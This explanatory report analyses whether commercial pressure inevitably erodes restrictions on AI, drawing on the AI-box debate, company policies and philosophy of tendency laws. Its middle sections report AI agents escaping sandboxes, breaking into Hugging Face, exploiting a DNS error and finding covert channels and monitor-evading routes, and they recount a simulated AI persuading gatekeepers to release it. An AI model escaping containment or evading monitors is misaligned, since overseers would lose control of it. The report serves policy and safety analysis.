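# Does usefulness pressure always defeat restrictions on AI? How the claim can be tested

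## The claim and the AI isolation debate it came from

The usefulness-pressure claim is the prediction that if a restriction makes artificial intelligence (AI) less useful, whoever it binds will eventually give it up. The restriction may be a law, a company policy or a habit of caution among engineers. On this view, restrictions fail because someone could gain money, speed or military advantage by ignoring them. People use the claim when they argue about whether governments could slow AI development, whether companies will keep their safety promises, and whether anyone would keep a dangerous system isolated from the rest of the world.

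The claim developed from the last of those arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, and his colleague Nate Soares keep a website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One page, *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, begins its answer with "They won't." Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies will give an AI as much access as they can, because an AI that can read email and use the web is more profitable than one that can't. They also argue that a company that held back would only leave the future to someone more reckless.

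### The proposal to isolate advanced AI

Researchers call this kind of isolation *boxing*. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, define it as the attempt to cut a powerful AI off from the world, except for limited communication with a human liaison. The idea dates back to at least 1993, when Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credited an early version to the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. Drexler thought that people could confine superhuman machines, physically or by rules, then examine their output and use it safely.

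Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He argued against physical confinement with a thought experiment in which you are shut in your house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with advice that helped them and incidentally set you free. He argued against rules built into the machine's mind on the grounds that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less capable than an unrestricted machine, and people competing with one another would favour the more dangerous one. He thought laws would fail for the same reason, because the economic, military and even artistic advantage of each advance was so great that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is nearly the modern form of the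 usefulness-pressure claim, 29 years before ChatGPT, though Vinge applied it to laws and built-in rules, not to physical confinement.

In 2002, after meeting people who were sure they could refuse to release a confined AI whatever it told them, Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours. The other player, the gatekeeper, could simply keep refusing, and would collect a small sum for doing so. Yudkowsky offered Nathan Russell $10 in March and David McFadzean $20 in July. Both let him out, and by agreement neither side has revealed what he said. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three more games for larger stakes, of which he won one and lost two.

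Yudkowsky won three of five games while playing a superintelligence, a striking record for a human, but he called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They are even weaker evidence about usefulness pressure, because the games tested whether talk can persuade a gatekeeper to release an AI, which is a separate question from whether profit can. The gatekeepers had no customers waiting and no rival about to release first, and the only real money at stake rewarded keeping the AI in.

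The objection that does concern usefulness is called "safe but useless". Yudkowsky (2016) explained it, under that title, with a pair of scissors. Blades sharp enough to cut paper can also do some damage, and wrapping them in foam rubber makes them harmless but unable to cut paper. His AI example is a superintelligence whose only output is a single yes-or-no bit, where yes means that a given theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory. People could probably trust a yes, but nobody knows how to do much good with it.

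This is a point about a trade-off. Many arrangements between one bit and the open internet give up some usefulness for some safety, and the limits that AI companies have actually set are of that kind.

### What companies did with language models

In December 2021, OpenAI's researchers published *WebGPT*, a paper describing a version of GPT-3 that looked up answers in a text-only browser. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it. The browsing version had live web access during both training and use, but it could only send queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine and follow existing links. The researchers noted that with access to forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to build itself a reliable-looking reference. They judged the risk very low for such a weak model, and added that the burden of proof for giving models web access should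 rise with their capabilities, "even at train time".

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no web access, and many users did not notice. In *Misconceptions about large language models*, the programmer Simon Willison explained that the chatbot could not open the web addresses people pasted into it, even though it appeared to.

This lasted less than four months. On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, add-ons that let the chatbot reach outside services. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced the first twelve from other firms, including Expedia, Instacart and Slack. It also introduced two of OpenAI's own, a web browser and a code interpreter that runs programs the model writes. OpenAI said users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT launched. It also faced competition from Microsoft's new Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. According to ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser,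 Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023), the change brought ChatGPT level with Bing.

OpenAI let its browser tool fetch pages but not submit forms. It ran its code interpreter in a sandbox, a sealed-off software environment, with no internet connection. OpenAI acknowledged that cutting the connection "limits the functionality of our code sandbox", but thought it "the right initial tradeoff".

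Agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps instead of answering one question, came next. In October 2024 Anthropic, a rival developer, let its model Claude operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which filled in web forms for its users. By October 2026 OpenAI was designing many of its models to power agents such as Dots. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes these agents as browsing and using apps on a person's behalf.

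Demand was not strong every time a company loosened a restriction. Willison (2023) wrote in June that he used the browser and the code interpreter daily but had found no third-party plugin worth keeping. He also noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded that plugins lacked a proven market. So when a company drops a limit, that does not prove the limit was hurting the company much.

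### Would isolation fail, or would nobody try it?

Yudkowsky and Soares divide their answer under two headings, "They won't" and "It wouldn't work if they did". These are separate predictions, but people often treat them as one, partly because the older debate was mostly about whether a box could contain an AI. Bloom and Multicore list two challenges for boxing, stopping the AI from acting on the world and stopping it from talking its way out, but they don't include whether anyone would bother to build the box.

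Events in 2026 provided considerable evidence that AI systems can escape isolation. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in July, OpenAI agents under test used a software vulnerability to get out of a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 20 September, another OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that was meant to have no internet access. It exploited an error in the settings that translate web names into addresses. OpenAI then set teams of its own agents to attack its defences. Its statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), said the agents had found ways out of virtual machines (simulated computers that keep an agent apart from its host) and hardware channels through which agents could pass messages to one another.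 It also said they had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding it from the company's monitors.

All of that evidence concerns the claim "It wouldn't work if they did". None of it shows a company giving up isolation because it was expensive, and OpenAI responded to the escapes by strengthening its isolation measures.

The causes behind the two predictions can also be hard to separate. If experts persuade a company that no box will hold a superintelligence, the company has a reason other than profit to skip the box. The open connections of 2023 therefore have several possible explanations. Isolation may have cost too much, nobody may have expected it to work, or nobody may have thought models of that strength needed it, which is the reason OpenAI's *WebGPT* had given. Only the explanation about cost involves usefulness pressure.

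### Was isolation ever in force?

Connecting chatbots to the internet counts as a defeat for isolation only if OpenAI or someone else gave up a rule requiring it, and there is little sign of such a rule for the early chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares recall sceptics who, fifteen years earlier, objected that nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom of action. Those sceptics were predicting that other people would be careful. OpenAI's remark about a rising burden of proof was a principle with no threshold. ChatGPT's offline months look more like an unfinished product than a policy. When OpenAI announced plugins, it described the lack of fresh information as a shortcoming of language models and did not mention lifting a safeguard.

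Anyone who forecast in 2010 that leading AI systems would stay isolated was wrong, and profit is a plausible part of the explanation. But that forecast was about what companies would adopt, so its failure is not evidence of how long they keep a rule once they have it.

Narrower isolation rules did exist. The offline code interpreter is a clear example because its restriction has a date, a stated reason and an acknowledged drawback. The read-only browser is another, and its history supports the claim, since OpenAI was selling an agent that submitted forms less than two years later. Anyone recording that case would still have to establish whether OpenAI repealed the old limit or bypassed it with a new product.

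The clearest example came on 23 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had removed live internet access from the training of all its frontier models, the most capable ones it builds. It replaced that access with an "offline world", a stored copy of web material in which models can still learn to browse and search. The September escape was from this offline world, and it led to a pause in frontier training that ended on 1 October. Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares had written that AIs get no internet access during training. That was already untrue of WebGPT, and OpenAI's announcement implies that its frontier models had access too.

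This is an actual isolation rule, but a limited one, since it covers training while the company's products still go online. Engadget reports that OpenAI plans to keep the rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI has not explained what those safeguards would be. How much the rule hinders OpenAI's work is also in doubt. OpenAI maintains that training and most evaluation do not need the live internet. If so, the rule hinders the work fairly little, and its survival would be weak evidence against the claim. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer had made isolation sound harder in September, describing thousands of researchers who build and alter training environments that depend on many different resources and tools.

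### The terms

This report uses *restriction* to mean a rule or practice that stops an actor from building, using or selling something it otherwise could. OpenAI's offline-training rule is one, because the company had the live connection and removed it.

The *usefulness cost* of a restriction is the revenue, capability, speed or military advantage that it forgoes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whose view InfoCom reports, gave the example of separating AI data centres from the internet, a stricter measure than OpenAI's, which would in effect mean placing research teams inside the centres, in Iowa or wherever they are. Analysts must estimate this cost without considering whether the restriction survived. If they rate the cost as high because the restriction did not survive, or low because it did, they will find the claim confirmed every time.

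*Usefulness pressure* is the incentive to loosen a restriction on an AI because it makes the AI less useful. Adler's researchers in Iowa would feel this pressure whenever they wanted a colleague elsewhere to check a result.

*Abandonment* means that a restriction stops having effect, whether through repeal, rewriting, non-enforcement or open breach. OpenAI would abandon its training rule if it allowed live connections again for all its models, whether it announced the change or stopped checking. Allowing them for only one class of model would be a partial loosening, which needs a separate entry. A model's escape is neither abandonment nor a partial loosening, as long as the company is still trying to contain the model.

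The *hazard* is the chance that an actor will abandon a restriction during a given period, usually a year, if the restriction is in force when the period starts. If 20 restrictions are in force on 1 January and actors abandon 3 of them by the end of December, the hazard for that year is 3 in 20, or 15 per cent. If the hazard stayed at 15 per cent a year, about 44 per cent of restrictions would still be in force after five years and about 20 per cent after ten.

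A *censored case* is a restriction still in force when observation stops, so its final duration is unknown. OpenAI's training rule was a censored case at the end of October 2026, and classifying it as a lasting success or an eventual failure would be a guess.

### Four positions

People who argue about the claim hold one of four positions, though few name theirs. Some think usefulness pressure always wins, so a restriction that makes AI less useful can only delay the outcome. Others think the pressure always pushes towards abandoning such restrictions, but that other causes, such as strong enforcement or the fear of an accident, can outweigh it. A more sceptical group objects that no event could contradict the claim as people usually state it, because it includes no deadline and no independent measure of how much usefulness a restriction gives up. A fourth group thinks such restrictions often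 last under the right conditions, and that the useful work is finding out what those conditions are.

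## The view that usefulness pressure wins every time

The claim that usefulness pressure always wins is a *strict law*, a generalisation meant to hold in every case, so one clear exception refutes it. Hardly anyone who writes about AI companies defends such a law. The best-known writers on this side made narrower predictions, mostly about isolation or about rules that companies write for themselves. To extend these predictions to every case, you have to combine their account of competition with simple arithmetic about repeated chances.

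### How far its advocates go

When Yudkowsky and Soares write "They won't", they are talking about isolating AI. They qualify even that claim, since *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* predicts that people will build AI deeply into the economy "absent a radical change of course". In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on their website, they argue that governments could keep to a treaty against superintelligence, and they propose a text for one in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

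They trust a treaty because they think leaders who understood the danger would see nothing to gain by cheating. They concede that a state might cheat if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. For such states, they propose monitoring and, if necessary, military force. So they expect usefulness pressure to win where someone sees a profit and nobody stops them, which allows for restrictions that last.

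In *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, published on 29 July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) "on their own can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". An RSP sets out the safeguards a company must have before it trains or releases more capable models.

Hermle and Leicht argued that leading models cost so much to train that developers depend on giant technology companies and large investors. Those backers are unlikely to spend billions on a model that its developer might then refuse to sell. Even a developer that cares about safety must therefore act like a profit-maximiser, or its backers will take their computing power elsewhere. No outsider can force a company to keep an RSP, and Hermle and Leicht doubted that embarrassment would. Meta had not published an RSP at the time, and its AI business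 did not seem to suffer.

"Will" makes the claim strong, but "on their own" limits it. Hermle and Leicht wanted people to put less hope in company rules and more in legislation. They also accepted that safety and profit often coincide, because reliable AI is usually the better product.

Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, credits them with predicting what followed in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She reports a "consistent pattern" at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in which safety commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model, but she limits this claim to "recent months". She makes a bolder forecast that rules companies write for themselves "will converge on the weakest rules". That forecast doesn't cover rules written by an outside body, which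 she proposes as the remedy. The Midas Project began in 2024 as a campaign to push companies into stronger self-governance, which suggests that the group didn't think voluntary rules always fail.

Vinge came closer to the strict law with his 1993 prediction that even government bans would fail.

### How competition wears down a restriction

A company that keeps a restriction bears the full loss of usefulness, while other people get most of the safety benefit. Suppose a rule costs a developer $100 million a year in profit and prevents $1 billion a year in expected damage, of which $20 million would have fallen on the developer. The rule is well worth having, but keeping it leaves the developer $80 million a year worse off.

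A rival without the rule can then take the developer's customers. Harris (2024), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, gave an example from social media. In 2018 Facebook cut back on viral videos in favour of posts from friends and family. TikTok supplied the viral videos instead, and Facebook and Instagram later tried to win back their lost market share with Reels, a similar kind of video. The story fits the mechanism, although TikTok might have grown just as fast if Facebook had changed nothing.

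Hermle and Leicht rely most on the next step, in which investors and suppliers of computing power favour the looser firm. One of their examples is the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Within hours, they write, Microsoft almost took away most of the company's computing power and talent. That is good evidence of an investor's power but weaker evidence about restrictions, because the board complained about Altman's candour and didn't name any safety rule that he wanted to drop. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a research proposal on this question, calls the role of investors in the AI race "unclear". Customers don't reliably reward looser firms either, as OpenAI learned from plugins.

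A company that accepts lower profits for the sake of safety may also lose its influence over how the technology develops if it falls behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives this as a reason for no longer promising to reach acceptable risk levels regardless of what other developers do. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead, Anthropic argues, the least careful companies would decide how fast the technology moved, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research.

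The strict law depends on this step more than any other, because it makes concern about safety a reason to loosen restrictions. This step is also hard to check. Anthropic admits that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy based on a forecast, and a company that simply wanted more revenue could give the same explanation.

Finally, a restriction survives only if the company decides to keep it every time it comes up for review. A company can refuse to loosen a rule at nine annual reviews and drop it at the tenth. Anthropic issued nine versions of its RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. A new version doesn't have to loosen anything, but each revision is an opportunity to do so.

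A rule can also lose its effect even if its wording doesn't change. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If the company had found those capabilities, its rule would have required a costly slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but such pressure returns with each new model a company has to test.

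When one company loosens its restrictions, the others face more pressure to loosen theirs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments further. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI's rules already took competitors into account by April 2025, when it said it might release a "critical risk" model if a competitor had released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

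### What if the rule binds everyone?

Many people inside the companies accept this account of competition. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among those who signed it. According to The AI Daily Brief, the signatories argued that competitive pressure prevents any company or country from slowing down alone.

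They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing down in case it becomes necessary, Fortune (2026) reported, rather than concluding that slowing down is impossible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If the comparison is right, the companies should welcome a rule that binds them all.

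A government-enforced rule that covers every major competitor is a serious problem for the view that usefulness pressure always wins. That pressure mostly depends on a rival who is free to do what the restricted company can't. Under such a rule, nobody gains customers or influence by loosening restrictions first.

An advocate can reply that the first step still applies. The restriction still burdens each company, so each has a reason to cheat or to lobby for repeal. Hermle and Leicht say that large AI companies were, behind closed doors, among the fiercest opponents of the European Union's AI Act and of SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California. Usefulness pressure can certainly reach legislators, but the mechanism explains only why companies would lobby, and the strict law holds only if they win every time.

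### The arithmetic of repeated chances

The best argument for "every time" is that a restriction has to survive year after year. Suppose every restriction has the same 10 per cent chance of ending each year. Its chance of surviving is then 0.9 for one year, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for two, and 0.9ⁿ for *n* years. After ten years, 35 per cent of restrictions would still be in force, and after twenty, 12 per cent.

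A company could therefore be very likely to keep its rule in any given year and still be almost certain to lose it eventually. This is true for any constant hazard above zero. The argument is strong because it holds even if the pressure is never overwhelming. It is also hard to refute, because there is no date by which the rule is predicted to fail.

The 10 per cent figure is only an illustration, as neither Hermle and Leicht nor Gallagher estimates a rate. The conclusion also depends heavily on how the hazard changes over time. Gallagher thinks the pressure to weaken commitments grows as the commercial stakes rise. If the hazard began at 5 per cent and rose by five percentage points a year, only 3 per cent of restrictions would last ten years.

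The hazard could just as well fall as a restriction gets older. After some years, a company may have staff whose job is to apply the restriction, and customers may expect it. The table compares a constant hazard with two that start at the same level and fall.

| Yearly hazard | In force after 10 years | After 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | 12% | Under 0.01% |
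| 10% divided by the year number (10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on) | 74% | 69% | 59% |
| Halves every year (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

If the hazard halves every year, about 81 per cent of restrictions would never end. Abandonment is certain in the long run only if the sum of the yearly hazards grows without limit, and here the sum never exceeds 20 per cent. In the middle row the sum does grow without limit, so all of those restrictions would eventually end, but most would still be in force after everyone who wrote them had died.

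The average hazard for a group of restrictions can fall even when no single restriction becomes more secure. Suppose half of all restrictions have a hazard of 19 per cent a year and the other half have a hazard of 1 per cent. The average in the first year is 10 per cent, as before. More of the fragile ones fail early, so by the eleventh year the average hazard among those still in force is about 3 per cent. After twenty years 42 per cent of the original group survive, whereas anyone who assumed that the first-year average would continue would have predicted 12 per cent.

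### Restrictions that return

The calculation also treats abandonment as final. Suppose actors abandon 10 per cent of the restrictions in force each year and bring back 5 per cent of the abandoned ones. The share in force would then settle at one third, even though almost every restriction would lapse at some point.

Anthropic's current policy provides for a return of this kind. In it, Anthropic commits to following its stricter recommendations for the whole industry if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Nobody knows whether that condition will ever hold, or how confident Anthropic would need to be.

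If a company stops isolating a superintelligence for one month and the system escapes for good, restoring the rule won't help. People who fear that outcome can reasonably count a single lapse as a defeat. A lapse in a rule against, say, training on customers' emails also does harm, but the company can stop the training and the rule can protect people again.

### Cheap restrictions end too

Even if every restriction did end eventually, that wouldn't show that usefulness pressure was responsible, because the calculation includes how often restrictions end but not why. Restrictions also end because companies close, products go out of use and new managers rewrite old policies. For reasons like these, a restriction that didn't reduce usefulness might still have a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, and it would end just as surely as one that did, only later.

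Evidence about why restrictions are abandoned has to come from comparing them. On the *comparative reading* of the claim, actors abandon restrictions that reduce usefulness more sooner or more often than otherwise similar restrictions that reduce it less. If the annual hazard of abandonment were 10 per cent for the first group and 2 per cent for the second, 12 per cent of the first and 67 per cent of the second would still be in force after twenty years. That gap would be evidence of usefulness pressure, even though neither group would last for ever.

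## The view that usefulness pressure is a tendency other causes can outweigh

A *tendency* is a cause that pushes towards an outcome whenever it is present, even when other causes prevent the outcome. A restriction that makes AI much less useful could last thirty years without counting against the view that usefulness pressure is a tendency, provided another cause kept the restriction in place.

The idea comes from John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher and economist, who used it to explain how economics could be a science even though its generalisations had many exceptions.

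### Moving and tending to move

In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill wrote that a body pushed by a force tends to move in the direction of the force "even when counteracted", because the force still contributes as much as it would if nothing opposed it. He thought it was too weak to say only that the body moves that way unless something prevents it. The philosopher Hausman (2023) quotes the passage at length in *Inexactness in Economic Theory*.

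If two people push equally hard on opposite sides of a door, the door stays still while both keep pushing. We learn nothing about this situation from being told that the door moves "unless prevented", but if we know that both people are pushing, we can work out what happens when one of them gets tired.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) quotes Mill's own example, a reply to people who thought a floating balloon was an exception to the law that heavy bodies fall. Mill wrote that the real law is that heavy bodies *tend* to fall. The balloon is heavy too, but the air holds it up.

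Suppose a company keeps a costly safety rule only because a regulator would fine it for dropping the rule. The "unless prevented" version of the usefulness-pressure claim does not apply to this company. Mill's version does, because the cost still gives the company a reason to drop the rule, and a smaller fine or a larger cost could lead it to do so.

### Four readings of the claim

Hausman asks what it can mean to call a generalisation true when it has known exceptions. He considers four answers, and each gives the claim about AI a different meaning.

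| Reading | The claim about AI restrictions |
|---|---|
| Statistical | Actors abandon most restrictions that make AI less useful within, say, ten years. |
| Approximate | Every company's restrictions stay close to whatever would earn it the most profit. |
| Qualified | If nothing interferes, actors abandon restrictions that make AI less useful. |
| Tendency | The usefulness cost of a restriction always pushes towards abandonment, whatever else is acting on it. |

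Hausman finds the statistical reading of little use in economics. A frequency needs a *reference class*, the set of comparable cases from which the rate is calculated, and he knows of no one who has measured how often firms fail to maximise profit. The statistical reading deserves more attention here than he gives it, because people can count restrictions, which have start and end dates.

The approximate reading works well for Newton's mechanics, which is accurate to within a small margin for anything that moves much more slowly than light. It works badly for companies because, as Hausman points out, firms do not always act even roughly as profit maximisation requires. For AI, a single company that kept a rule for ten years, even though it cost a tenth of the company's revenue, would be a clear exception.

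The qualified reading adds a *ceteris paribus clause*, meaning "other things being equal" or "if nothing interferes". Hausman adopted this reading in the first edition of his book. Its drawback is that something nearly always interferes. A regulator, worried staff or an insurer may support a restriction on an AI company, and then the qualified claim doesn't apply. Critics add that the claim becomes trivial if anything that saves a restriction counts as interference.

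The tendency reading does apply to these cases, which is why Hausman considers it closer to Mill and to how most economists think. But he doubts that it differs much from the qualified reading. To calculate the path of a cannonball, you need the law of inertia, the law of gravity and a rule for adding their effects, which can itself be a further law. Anyone who calls something a tendency relies on such a rule, perhaps without noticing. For usefulness pressure, we would need a rule for how a loss of profit combines with the threat of a fine, a lawsuit or public anger.

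### Other things equal, or other things right

"Other things being equal" is ambiguous. Schurz (2002), in *Ceteris paribus laws*, distinguishes two main meanings. A *comparative* law describes what happens when one factor changes and the others stay the same. For example, the more alcohol a driver has drunk, the more likely an accident becomes. An *exclusive* law describes what happens when disturbing factors are absent. For example, planets follow elliptical orbits as long as no force other than the sun's gravity noticeably affects them.

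The comparative version of the claim about AI applies at any level of enforcement, as long as enforcement is equally strong for the restriction that reduces usefulness more and the one that reduces it less. Under the exclusive version, actors abandon restrictions that make AI less useful when nothing stops them, so that version doesn't cover cases with serious enforcement.

Schurz considers every kind of ceteris paribus law testable except exclusive laws that never specify their disturbing factors. He calls such laws "almost vacuous". *Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris Rectis Laws* (Schurz 2014) later explains the contrast in terms of logic. A comparative law covers every combination of values that the other factors might take, while a law that only requires the other factors to be "right" needs just one combination in which the outcome follows. It is easy to believe that a company would drop any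 costly rule at *some* degree of neglect, but much bolder to claim that extra cost raises the hazard at every level of enforcement.

Such laws can also be understood more loosely, as stating what normally happens. For example, birds can normally fly, although an injured one can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schurz thinks laws of this type imply that most cases fit, so people can test them by counting cases. He expects most cases to fit on evolutionary grounds, since living things and social systems that often strayed from their normal working state would not have survived.

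For this argument to apply to AI, competition would have to eliminate companies that keep costly rules, over many rounds and among many companies. Only a handful of companies have been building the most capable models, and for only a few years. Wolfgang Spohn, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, applies the idea of normality to the background conditions instead. On his approach, the claim about AI would hold under the conditions we usually expect. If those include company rules that no outsider enforces, the claim wouldn't cover what happens once a government begins enforcing them.

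### Testing the comparative version without a full list of causes

A randomised experiment can test the comparative version without first listing everything else that affects whether a restriction survives. The experimenter splits the cases into two groups at random, changes one factor in one group, and compares the results. Because the split is random, the groups should be alike in all other respects, including ones nobody has thought of, apart from random error.

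A regulator could require 200 AI developers to keep records of what their systems do, and randomly assign 100 of them a version of the rule that costs more to follow. If 30 developers in the costlier group and 12 in the other group had abandoned the rule after three years, that would be good evidence that cost matters, because a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. This would be true even if the regulator didn't know why any particular developer gave up. If the numbers were 13 and 12, the result would count against the comparative version.

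Such a result would apply most strongly to developers like those in the experiment. The treatment can also change something other than what the experiment is meant to test. The encyclopedia gives the example of a new teaching method that beats an old one only because its novelty motivates the teachers. Similarly, a more burdensome record-keeping rule might attract closer inspection, and the experiment would then measure the combined effect of the burden and the inspection.

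Regulators rarely assign rules at random, so researchers will mostly have to compare existing restrictions that are as alike as possible. To test a comparative law as Schurz defines it, they need to hold constant only the factors that the changing factor doesn't influence. If a costly rule leads companies to lobby for fewer inspectors, the loss of inspectors is part of the cost's effect. Researchers who compared only restrictions with equal numbers of inspectors would miss that part.

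The opposite error is at least as likely. Governments may give up the most usefulness to restrict the things they fear most, and then enforce those restrictions hardest. In the records, these restrictions would then outlast ones that gave up less, even if the lost usefulness made every one of them less likely to last.

### A restriction that survives the pressure

The developer in the earlier example would gain $80 million a year by dropping its safety rule, because it would make $100 million in extra profit and lose $20 million from damage to itself.

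The example can also include three other causes. A regulator has a 20 per cent chance of catching a developer that drops the rule and fining it $300 million, so the expected fine is $60 million. Courts make the developer pay for another $40 million of the damage. Some customers leave, which reduces its profit by $15 million a year.

| Effect of dropping the rule | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Profit regained | +100 |
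| Damage that already fell on the developer | −20 |
| Enforcement: expected fine | −60 |
| Liability: extra damages in court | −40 |
| Reputation: lost customers | −15 |
| **Net gain** | **−35** |

The developer keeps the rule because dropping it would lose $35 million a year. This could not happen if usefulness pressure always defeated restrictions. If the pressure is a tendency, it still has the same value as before, shown in the top row, but other causes outweigh it.

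You can see the pressure by changing the other numbers. If the regulator closes, the net gain from dropping the rule becomes +$25 million, and the developer drops it. If the regulator stays but the rule's cost rises to $150 million a year, the net gain is +$15 million, and the developer also drops it.

If the rule costs $130 million, the net gain from dropping it is −$5 million, so the developer keeps it and an observer sees no change. But a much smaller fall in the chance of a fine would now lead the developer to drop it. When the rule cost $100 million, the chance would have had to fall from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. At $130 million, a fall to 18 per cent would be enough. Pressure can therefore build for years without any visible loosening, and an observer who records only whether the rule is still in force will miss it.

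The figures are invented, and real companies don't know them this precisely. The model also assumes that the causes can be added together. That assumption is harmless when one company is adding up dollar amounts, but much of what keeps a restriction in place isn't measured in dollars.

### When usefulness strengthens support for limits

Talk of tendencies makes sense only if causes combine in a stable way. Hausman's condition is roughly that the combined effect of several causes must be a fixed function, such as a sum or a product, of the effects each has by itself. Each cause must also keep operating in the same way whatever the others are doing. Forces in physics meet this condition. Pouring water over salt does not, because the water's effect depends on which other chemicals are present.

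Usefulness pressure may not meet the condition, because the capabilities that make an AI system more useful can also make it look more dangerous. A system that can work for a week without supervision is worth far more to a customer than one that needs help every ten minutes, but it could also do far more harm before anyone noticed. Restricting a more capable system therefore means giving up more usefulness, but more people may also support the restriction.

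OpenAI's treatment of web access during training fits this pattern. The company allowed live access for the weak model in *WebGPT* and removed it from frontier training five years later, when its models were far more useful and some had escaped isolation. This is only one example, and the escapes may have mattered more than the models' general capability. OpenAI also loosened the limits on its products over the same years.

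In the model, a more capable system could give the developer more reason to keep its rule, even if the rule also costs more. Suppose the system raises the cost of the rule from $100 million to $150 million a year, but also alarms legislators, who fund enough inspectors to raise the chance of a fine from 20 to 50 per cent. The expected fine is now $150 million. If nothing else changes, dropping the rule would lose the developer $75 million a year, compared with $35 million before. The developer has more reason to keep the rule than before once the chance of a fine passes about 37 per cent, because the expected fine has then risen by more than the cost of the rule.

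Usefulness pressure is still a tendency in this example. Greater capability increased both alarm and profit, and the extra profit on its own still pushed towards abandoning the restriction. If two systems were equally alarming, the restriction that gave up more profit would be the weaker one. But anyone who forecast from usefulness alone would have wrongly expected the restriction to weaken as capability grew.

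For some systems it may be impossible to find such a pair. An AI that finds flaws in software is useful both to the company that wants to fix them and to a thief who wants to exploit them. Researchers can't make this system much better at its job without also making it more dangerous. If the usefulness itself alarms people, their alarm is part of its effect, just as lobbying was part of the effect of cost. The total effect of greater usefulness could then be to make a restriction more secure, and the claim that losing usefulness always pushes towards abandoning a restriction would be false.

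Mill simply asserted that economic causes combine stably. Hausman thinks this assumption can be justified only by working out what several causes should do together and checking whether they do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reason to doubt the assumption, since causes in even moderately complex systems usually interact, and comparative laws about those systems hold only within limits.

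The claim about AI should therefore include a limit too. A defensible version is that, among restrictions on systems that people consider about equally dangerous, actors abandon a restriction sooner or more often when it sacrifices more usefulness. James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, whose work the encyclopedia describes, argue that a generalisation can explain things if it holds across some range of changes, wide or narrow. Only evidence about actual restrictions can settle how wide that range is for usefulness pressure.

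### What the tendency reading gives up

If usefulness pressure always wins, OpenAI will one day restore live internet access to its frontier training. Someone who thinks the pressure is a tendency can't predict this without also knowing how strong the opposing causes are and how they are likely to change.

*The inexact science of economics* (2010) makes this objection to economic theory in general. It argues that a prediction that holds only "in the absence of confounding causal factors" is useless if economic processes rarely or never operate in isolation, and concludes that inexact laws are no basis for predicting events. The encyclopedia quotes a related complaint about explanation from the philosophers John Earman and John Roberts. They argue that pointing to a tendency doesn't explain what happened if nobody knows whether the tendency is strong enough to outweigh other causes.

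Both objections work against people who cite usefulness pressure after every loosened rule and never estimate anything else. They are weaker against the comparative version, which supports predictions about groups. Suppose 200 developers follow the same rule, and the total penalty for dropping it is spread evenly among them from $50 million to $250 million a year. If the rule costs each developer $100 million a year, 50 of them gain by dropping it. If the cost rises to $150 million, 100 of them do. A forecaster who knew only the spread of penalties could predict that the number would double, but not which developers would drop the rule.

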